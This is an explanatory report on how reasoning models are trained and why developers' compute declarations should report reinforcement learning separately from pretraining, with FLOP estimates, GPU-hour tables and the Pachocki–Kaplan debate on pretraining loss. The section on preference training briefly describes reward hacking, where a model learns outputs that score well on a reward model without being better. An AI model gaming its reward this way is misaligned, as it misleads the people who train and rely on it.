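# Reporting reinforcement learning and post-training compute separately for reasoning models

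## How a reasoning model is trained and where the compute goes

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the other leading developers have since adopted the approach. Training starts with pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text. Post-training, which covers everything after that, teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. The most important post-training method for reasoning is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

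All of this takes computation, which developers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and training a large model can take 10^24 of them or more. In a compute declaration, a developer tells a regulator, a competitor or the public how many FLOP it used, and a reader with no access to the model can then estimate what it can do. Until 2024 a single total worked reasonably well for this, because pretraining accounted for nearly all of it. Reinforcement learning now also uses a lot of compute and has its own effect on capability, and a single total does not show how the developer divided compute between the two.

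### Pretraining

A model begins as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. During pretraining, it processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training algorithm measures the prediction's error and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The average error is called the loss. The model that results from pretraining, called the base model, can continue almost any text plausibly, but it answers questions unreliably because most of its training text does not consist of questions followed by good answers.

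A rule of thumb gives the compute for this stage:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When the network processes a token, it performs two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. This count leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which matters little unless the documents are very long.

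For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula uses the smaller parameter count because idle parameters perform no operations. The estimate is therefore 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using 671 billion instead would make it about 18 times as large.

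Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage on selected data, often called midtraining. The Allen Institute for AI documented this closely for Olmo 3, a family of models whose data and training code it released in full. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-parameter version was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly natural text, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 100 billion that included many long documents. The institute deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data, so the base model had already been trained on some of what post-training would teach. These late stages use little of the base model's training compute. For the previous generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) puts the main pretraining stage at 90–95% of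 the base model's training FLOP.

### Fine-tuning on examples and on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on a much smaller collection of prompts paired with good responses. For a reasoning model, the responses include long worked solutions, often written by other models. The arithmetic per token is the same as in pretraining, so the factor of six still applies.

The next stage trains the model on judgements of which answers are better. In the version OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related method that takes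 less compute, trains the language model on the pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Olmo 3 used DPO at this stage.

Preference training tends to stay short because a reward model only approximates what people want. With enough training, a language model will learn to produce outputs that score well without being better, a failure known as reward hacking. Guo and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on the DeepSeek-V3 base. Its last RL stage ran for 1,700 steps, and they used preference rewards only in the final 400.

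### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the answer. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Nathan Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, where any score rests on learned preferences, with a request for the sum of all primes below 20, where a program can compare the answer with 77. For some coding tasks, a program can run tests on the result. Such checks are much harder to exploit than a reward model, and training against them can continue for thousands of steps.

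The primes problem, though far too easy for a current model, illustrates one step of the method DeepSeek used. The model receives the problem and produces sixteen separate attempts, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Suppose four end in 77 and twelve do not, because some omit 2 and others count 1 or 9 as a prime. A checking program extracts each final answer and gives the four correct attempts a reward of 1 and the other twelve a reward of 0. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, here 25%.

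The algorithm next compares each rollout with its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make every token of the correct rollouts somewhat more probable in its context, and every token of the wrong ones somewhat less. It keeps the change small by limiting how much the objective can gain from shifting a token's probability in one update, and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model. It doesn't grade the reasoning itself, so a correct rollout that made a mistake halfway and recovered gets the same advantage as one without mistakes.

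If all sixteen rollouts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though the developer used compute to generate it. Developers therefore screen problems by pass rate, and Lambert says they commonly keep those the model solves roughly 20–80% of the time.

A real training step covers many problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that went straight from the base model to RL, Guo and colleagues used 32 questions per step with sixteen rollouts each, and ran 10,400 steps. That is about 5.3 million rollouts, each up to 32,768 tokens long, or 65,536 in the last part of training. They also rewarded correct formatting, which the example above ignores. The rollouts grew longer during training, though nobody told the model to write more, because longer reasoning more often reached the right answer.

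Developers do not all run the training stages in the same order. DeepSeek-R1 had a small round of supervised fine-tuning, then RL on reasoning tasks, then more fine-tuning that drew on the model's own filtered outputs, then a final RL stage with mixed rewards. Recipes in 2026 are more complicated. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes developers using separate RL runs to train a specialist model for each domain, then using the specialists as teachers for the single model they release.

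### Where the compute goes

Olmo 3 is a useful case because its developers published the number of GPU-hours used in each stage. A GPU-hour is one processor in use for one hour, however many operations it performs. The table gives the counts from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) for the final training runs of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Share |
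|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | 86.3% |
| Midtraining (two runs) | 29,058 | 2.4% |
| Long-document training | 23,497 | 1.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (two runs) | 18,070 | 1.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 661 | 0.1% |
| RL on checkable tasks | 95,900 | 7.9% |

Pretraining uses most of the compute, and RL uses several times as much as the rest of post-training combined. One supervised fine-tuning run covered about 22 billion tokens in some 9,000 GPU-hours, while the RL stage trained on fewer tokens, 18.7 billion, but took 95,900 GPU-hours, more than ten times as many. RL takes longer because the model first has to generate the text one token at a time, whereas fine-tuning uses existing text and can process all the tokens of a passage at once. The Olmo rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 68,500 of the RL stage's GPU-hours.

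The remaining hours went to the processors that update the model, which Morrison and colleagues found sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts. During pretraining, the processors ran at about 41% of their peak rate, a proportion known as utilisation. An hour of RL therefore involved far fewer operations than an hour of pretraining. RL's share of the FLOP must be well below its 7.9% share of the hours, so a declaration in GPU-hours would describe the same model quite differently from one in FLOP.

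The table also leaves out experiments and failed runs. Across the Olmo 3 family, these used more than four times as many GPU-hours as the final runs.

### Estimating capability from declared compute

The best way to learn what a model can do is to test it. But a government may have no right to test a model, or may need to decide which models to test before they exist. A company deciding whether to hold back its own next model will seldom get access to a rival's unreleased one. Both can still estimate capability from inputs such as training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains why regulators in the United States and the European Union chose this measure: it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The paper recommends using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier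 AI* (2024) accepts compute as a proxy for capability but considers it a very imperfect proxy for risk.

The correlation rests on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate compute to loss or to performance. The simplest is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Loss doesn't directly measure what a regulator cares about, but the relationship between compute and performance on practical tests is fairly regular too. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law relates the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. Two developers with different ratios, data or methods can use the same FLOP and get different models, so estimates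 from compute have always been rough.

Before late 2024, reporting only pretraining compute was good enough for two reasons. Post-training added little compute, so the pretraining figure nearly equalled the total. Finished models also gained little from working longer on a question. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that models such as the original GPT-4 had sharply diminishing returns when users prompted them for longer chains of reasoning. Readers could therefore ignore test-time compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer, which depends mostly on how many tokens it writes.

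o1 undid both conditions. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), two charts show the model's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Accuracy rises steadily with the compute spent on RL in one chart, and with test-time compute in the other. On the 2024 papers o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, managed 9% or 12%, depending on which of the announcement's figures one takes. With 1,000 attempts per problem and a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%.

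OpenAI did not publish its recipe, but DeepSeek published one in January 2025. DeepSeek's results isolate the effect of RL more cleanly because they follow a single model through training. R1-Zero's pass rate on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL, while its pretraining compute stayed at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1 million for the RL phase of R1, while leading laboratories at the time often spent tens of millions on pretraining one model.

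Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a shift from ever larger pretraining runs to heavy RL on existing pretrained models, and gives o1, o3 and GPT-5 as products of that shift. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. In that estimate, pretraining falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training, including RL, rises from 5% to 55%. These are shares of all the computing the two companies do, not of any one model's training, and the later quarters are projections. Even so, Olmo 3's 8% is a poor guide to frontier models.

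Proposals for mutual restraint among laboratories still rely on pretraining measurements. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's own loss curve. He called loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but pointed out that it does not depend on the RL stage.

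## Why pretraining compute alone misjudges a reasoning model

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki contains the clearest public evidence that pretraining measurements miss much of what a reasoning model can do. It compares several models' pretraining loss with their scores on a capability index, and some models with almost the same loss have very different scores.

### Models with the same pretraining loss

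Developers measure pretraining loss, the average prediction error, on text that the base model has not seen. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, then average the results. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right token, because e^−0.904 is about 0.405.

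The capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Anthropic adapted it from the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores do not match the public ones exactly. On the public index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150.

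The table gives Kaplan's figures as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

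OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so losses can be compared only within each company.

GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models. All three have about the same pretraining loss, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, has a clearly lower pretraining loss than all three but scores 12 points below o3. Ranking the four by pretraining loss would put GPT-4.5 first, but it comes third by score.

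By a rough calculation, the lower loss can explain little of o3's gain. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, o3's 0.002 drop in loss would be worth less than one point. To gain 22 points through pretraining alone, OpenAI would have had to lower the loss to about 0.84. This estimate uses a straight line through two models rather than a scaling law, but the gap is far too large for the choice of line to matter much.

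The Claude models follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Loss stayed the same to three decimal places across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "Claude 3.6" and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the index rose by 10.5 points. "Claude 3.6" is an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was Anthropic's first model with a reasoning mode.

These comparisons use loss, whereas compute declarations usually give FLOP. Loss is the better measure of what pretraining achieved because it reflects the quality of the data and methods as well as the amount of compute. If readers cannot tell GPT-4o from o3 by loss, they are even less able to do so from pretraining FLOP alone.

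However, these models differ in more than reinforcement learning. Claude 3.6 gained almost three points over Claude 3.5 before Anthropic had released any reasoning model, so other post-training improvements also raise the score. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, and the extra test-time compute raises their scores on the index. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure which base model it used for each release. Epoch AI treats GPT-4o as o1's likely predecessor, but considers it quite possible that OpenAI built o3 on a later model, GPT-4.1.

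The measurements have weaknesses. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in publicly available ones, so the two-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 is not safe to interpret. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI computed its losses on a small set of held-out data, so a difference as small as 0.002 could be noise. These weaknesses don't undermine the main observation, which depends on a 22-point gap between two OpenAI models, but they do mean that not all of the gap can be attributed to RL. Loss and index scores alone also don't show how many FLOP of RL were used.

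### How much extra pretraining would match the gain

Almost a year after o1 appeared, Epoch AI tried to express the benefit of reasoning training in units of pretraining compute. Its researchers asked how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's score, and they call the answer the compute-equivalent gain.

They began by collecting the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of models in OpenAI's GPT series. Through these points they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out as scores approach their ceiling. They then found o1's score on the curve, read off the pretraining compute that would have produced it, and divided:

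compute-equivalent gain = pretraining compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score ÷ pretraining compute of the ordinary model

On GPQA Diamond, which consists of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about nine. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models in its study most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts.

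A base model with 10^25 FLOP of pretraining would have a total of at most 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after reasoning training, but on GPQA Diamond it would perform like an ordinary model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A reader who looked up the declared total on the curve for ordinary models would underestimate the model by a factor of at least 7.5 in compute terms.

The ninefold figure is specific to one benchmark and one pair of models. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, with several versions of o1 and o3, and found gains on the order of tenfold. For the step from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about ten. With up to 64,000 reasoning tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The GPT models gained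 more on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while the Claude models did the opposite.

Reasoning training hardly helps on some tasks. Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and ordinary models on every benchmark in its collection and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. Scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. A plausible reason is that stories have no checkable answers and that locating a photograph depends on how well a model interprets images. This explanation doesn't always hold, since reasoning models do better on one benchmark that requires interpreting images, and several of them beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended, creative answers.

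Epoch AI acknowledges that the method is weak because there were few models to fit, some may have seen the test questions in training, and pairing reasoning models with their supposed predecessors involved guesswork. The curve also ignores improvements in pretraining methods, which probably makes the estimated gain too low. Part of the gain comes from longer answers rather than from the change RL made to the model. For very large gains, there may not be enough text for the equivalent pretraining run.

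The wide range matters more to readers of a declaration than the central estimate. Multiplying a pretraining figure by nine, or by any other constant, can't correct it, because the right multiplier for mathematics would be badly wrong for fiction. Benchmarks also tend to use short tasks with checkable answers, where reasoning models are strongest, so both the compute-equivalent gain and Anthropic's index may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary work.

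Later data suggest that the benefit kept growing after the initial jump. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. On three measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A conversion factor calculated from o1 would therefore have become outdated within months. These three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth showed no acceleration, but it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

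### How a single total hides reinforcement learning

Reporting only the sum of pretraining and RL compute can hide even a very large change in RL compute, because the pretraining run can be so much larger. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 10^26 FLOP and considers three amounts of RL.

| RL compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | RL relative to the first row | Total relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
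| 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^26 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^25 | 1.10 × 10^26 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 10^26 | 2.00 × 10^26 | 100 | 1.98 |

A tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total by 9%, and a hundredfold increase does not quite double it. If the developer rounds to one significant figure, the totals in the first two rows are identical. A developer that reported only pretraining compute would report 10^26 in all three cases.

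The general rule is short. If RL makes up a share s of the original total, and the developer multiplies RL by k while leaving everything else alone, then

new total ÷ old total = 1 + s × (k − 1)

In the first row, RL's share of compute, s, is about 1%, so multiplying RL compute by 100 adds about 99% to the total. The smaller RL's initial share, the harder it is to see its growth in the total. When RL already accounts for half the compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5.

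Even with a combined total, the reader would not know which stage had grown. A figure of 2 × 10^26 FLOP could mean 10^26 each of pretraining and RL, or 1.99 × 10^26 of pretraining and 10^24 of RL. The second model has nearly twice the pretraining of the first and a hundredth of its RL. Judging from GPT-4.5 and o3, the two could differ a good deal in mathematics and programming. Reporting the two stages separately would let the reader tell the models apart.

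Public statements about training compute usually give a single figure or a bound. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The disclosure matters for regulation because, as 机器之心 notes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. The bound is much less informative about capability, because a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining would fall under it with either 10^24 FLOP of RL or fifty times as much.

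### The case for pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki makes a serious argument for paying attention to pretraining. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly use an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. His preferred measure is perplexity, whose logarithm is the pretraining loss.

He describes such a model as a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to describing it as a predictor. A token to which the model gives probability p can be stored in about −log2(p) bits, so better predictions make the file smaller. A loss of 0.904 is about 1.3 bits per token. To predict computer code well, a model has to learn a lot about what the code does, so lower loss might go with broader ability.

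OpenAI's past models give this view some support. overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), lists the milestones in Pachocki's post: GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68–0.70. He also values loss because it does not reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, may reveal untested abilities early, and is available before RL begins. Raschka thinks interest in RL has distracted people from steady progress in pretraining, and he finds it striking how well loss still tracks the performance users perceive.

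Anthropic's own 2026 results support Pachocki's case more than Kaplan's older examples would suggest. 机器之心 gives these figures for the company's recent models, from highest loss to lowest.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
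| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Six of the seven models would rank in the same order by loss and by capability. The exception is the August internal model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. All seven come from one company within about half a year, so they probably had broadly similar post-training, and under those conditions loss appears to be a good guide to capability. But Anthropic was presumably improving its RL over the same months, which may account for some of the rise in the index. The August model already existed a month before Opus 5.5 came out, so newer post-training could explain why Opus 5.5 scored higher.

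A developer can judge whether its own models had similar post-training, but an outsider comparing models from different companies or years usually needs to know the RL compute to make even a rough judgement.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki's post lists advances outside pretraining as one of four challenges for a limit based on loss. Kaplan objects that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A good base model will be fairly capable after ordinary post-training, but its loss doesn't limit how much RL can add. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

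Pachocki and Kaplan disagree more about how to use loss than about what it measures. Pachocki would base common limits on it, while Kaplan would keep it as an early warning and also measure capability after post-training. Kaplan's argument is stronger for outsiders estimating what a finished model can do, because they need to know how capable the model might be and can't learn that from a lower bound.

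### How loss and capability have moved over time

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

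According to 机器之心, METR put the plausible range for this acceleration at about four to ten times and found that the ECI had not sped up to match. If the index had kept its earlier pace, a given fall in loss would now correspond to about one-seventh as many index points as before. So the relationship between loss and capability, which any forecast from pretraining depends on, has been unstable.

Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, just as reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.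 nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL may have reached Anthropic later, although others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with the research.

These observations suggest that a capability forecast based only on pretraining can be too low or too high. It would have missed OpenAI's gains of 2024 and 2025, when capability rose quickly and loss barely moved. A forecaster who then recalibrated on those years would have credited pretraining with improvements that came largely from RL, and so would have expected far too much capability gain when loss began to fall quickly in 2026.

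The 2026 acceleration in loss rests on a few models, and some of it may not be real. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts this himself. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between models from before and after the change. This would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 unless OpenAI changed its method again.

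It is also unclear how much further RL can go without better base models. A model learns nothing from problems it never solves, so a better base model widens the range of problems on which RL can work. But Larsen and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a developer could build one without any change in the pretraining compute it declares.

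## How much reinforcement learning compute developers have reported

Few developers have published RL compute figures that readers can use directly. The most detailed figures are for open models, while statements about the strongest models are mostly ratios and upper bounds.

DeepSeek-V3 gives a baseline from just before developers began to scale up RL for reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for training on longer documents and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training took about 0.2% of the total, or $10,000 at the report's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The 5,000 hours understate the compute behind the model's reasoning, because DeepSeek taught it to reason partly with outputs from its R1 series of reasoning models, and the cost table doesn't include the training of those models.

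The table below gives the main public statements in order of date. An outside estimate is one that somebody other than the developer calculated.

| Date | Model | Statement | Unit | What it leaves out | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 hours of post-training, 2.66 million of pretraining | GPU-hours | RL's share; training of the R1 models that supplied data | Disclosure |
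| Early 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP of RL | FLOP | Fine-tuning; experiments | Outside estimate |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | Ten times the training compute of o1 | Ratio | Size of either run; what the chart counts | Disclosure |
| May 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 hours of RL, or about 10^23 FLOP | GPU-hours, converted to FLOP | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs | Hours disclosed, FLOP an outside estimate |
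| May 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10^20 FLOP of RL | FLOP | Fine-tuning on o3-mini's outputs | Outside estimate |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | As much RL as pretraining; ten times Grok 3's RL | Ratio | Size of either stage | Disclosure, through press accounts |
| Feb 2026 | Composer 1.5 | More compute in post-training than in its base model's pretraining | Ratio | Size of either stage | Disclosure, through secondary accounts |
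| 2026 | Composer 2.5 | 85% of compute in additional training and RL | Share | RL's own share; the total | Disclosure |
| 2026 | Olmo 3 (32B) | 95,900 hours of RL, 7.9% of the final runs | GPU-hours | Experiments; failed runs | Disclosure |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic as a company | About 6% of R&D compute on safety | Share of one week's use | Individual models | Disclosure |
| Dec 2026 | Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 FLOP | FLOP, upper bound | Division between stages | Disclosure |

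The list is incomplete. Several Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax among them, have published further cost figures for reasoning models.

### The first reasoning models

When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute. On the chart, o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, whose full version had come out four months earlier. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI infers that it measured RL compute alone, because the chart includes an early version of o1 that scored around 25% with about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model whose entire training used so little compute would have solved almost none of the problems. The inference is convincing, but OpenAI had not published o1's RL compute, so readers could not use the ratio to calculate o3's.

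Epoch AI therefore used DeepSeek-R1 as a substitute, which had similar benchmark scores to o1. Epoch researcher Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's reasoning training generated about 2 trillion tokens and took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek's account of the training suggests a much lower number. Even if all of R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million rollouts had reached the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, the run would have produced 0.35 trillion tokens, about a sixth of Erdil's figure. At the same FLOP per token, that is roughly 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of V3's pretraining. This upper limit does not strictly apply to R1, which had its own RL runs, but those runs would have had to generate nearly six times as many tokens as the limit to match Erdil's figure.

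For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia disclosed the time and Epoch AI estimated the operations. Nvidia said that the RL stage took 140,000 hours on H100 processors, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation:

140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The 30% utilization figure comes from experience with large-scale training, and Epoch AI warns that RL may differ. At 10%, the estimate would be 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Nvidia also generated the rollouts at 8-bit precision, which doubles the processor's peak rate. With either adjustment, RL added less than 1% to the compute used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nvidia started from, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

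Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less RL compute. Its RL ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight rollouts per problem. Epoch AI assumed an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout, or about 460 million tokens in total. It then counted six FLOP per parameter per token, as for pretraining, which gives about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for the 14-billion-parameter model, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. Epoch guessed the average length from the midpoint of a graph, and its estimate omits the compute used to generate the rollouts, but including that would still leave the total under 10^20 FLOP.

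Llama-Nemotron Ultra had almost 4,000 times the RL compute of Phi-4-reasoning, yet both had impressive benchmark scores, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra's were comparable to those of R1 and o1. Before RL, both developers fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by stronger models. Nvidia used R1, and Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini. A developer can therefore report little RL compute because its model learned to reason from a model that another developer trained with RL. For this reason, Epoch AI doubts that either model is much of a guide to o1 or o3, which had no stronger reasoning models to learn from.

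Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on the RL stage. He said that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. DeepSeek-V3's training cost about $6 million for 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At that price, $0.1 million would buy about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, $1 million about 5 × 10^23, and $200 million about 10^26. Epoch AI is unsure whether Amodei had particular models in mind. His range of $0.1 million to $1 million fits the ceiling for R1-Zero, and it would put the RL compute behind the first reasoning models at less than a hundredth of that used in the largest training runs of the time.

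### Models with as much RL as pretraining

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced a very different balance between pretraining and RL compute for Grok 4. The company used equal amounts for each, a first for the industry, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025). Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* adds, from the same launch, that Grok 4 had ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3.

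If Grok 3 and Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining, the two ratios imply that Grok 3's RL compute was about a tenth of its pretraining compute. RL would then have risen from 9% of the total for Grok 3 to half for Grok 4, while the total grew by only about 80%.

None of the press accounts gives a unit for xAI's tenfold increase. If xAI was comparing GPU-hours, the ratio in FLOP would be lower, as it was for Olmo 3. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* describes RL at pretraining scale on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with improvements in infrastructure and algorithms that made training six times as compute-efficient. Some developers count such improvements as if they were extra compute. If xAI did so, its tenfold increase would amount to only about 1.7 times as many operations. Nothing suggests that it did, but the ratio alone doesn't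 rule this out.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains existing pretrained models further for programming, has reported even higher ratios. Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement, says that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further for Composer 1.5 than for the first Composer, using the same pretrained model. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) adds that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, then RL for the first Composer took at least 5% as much compute as pretraining.

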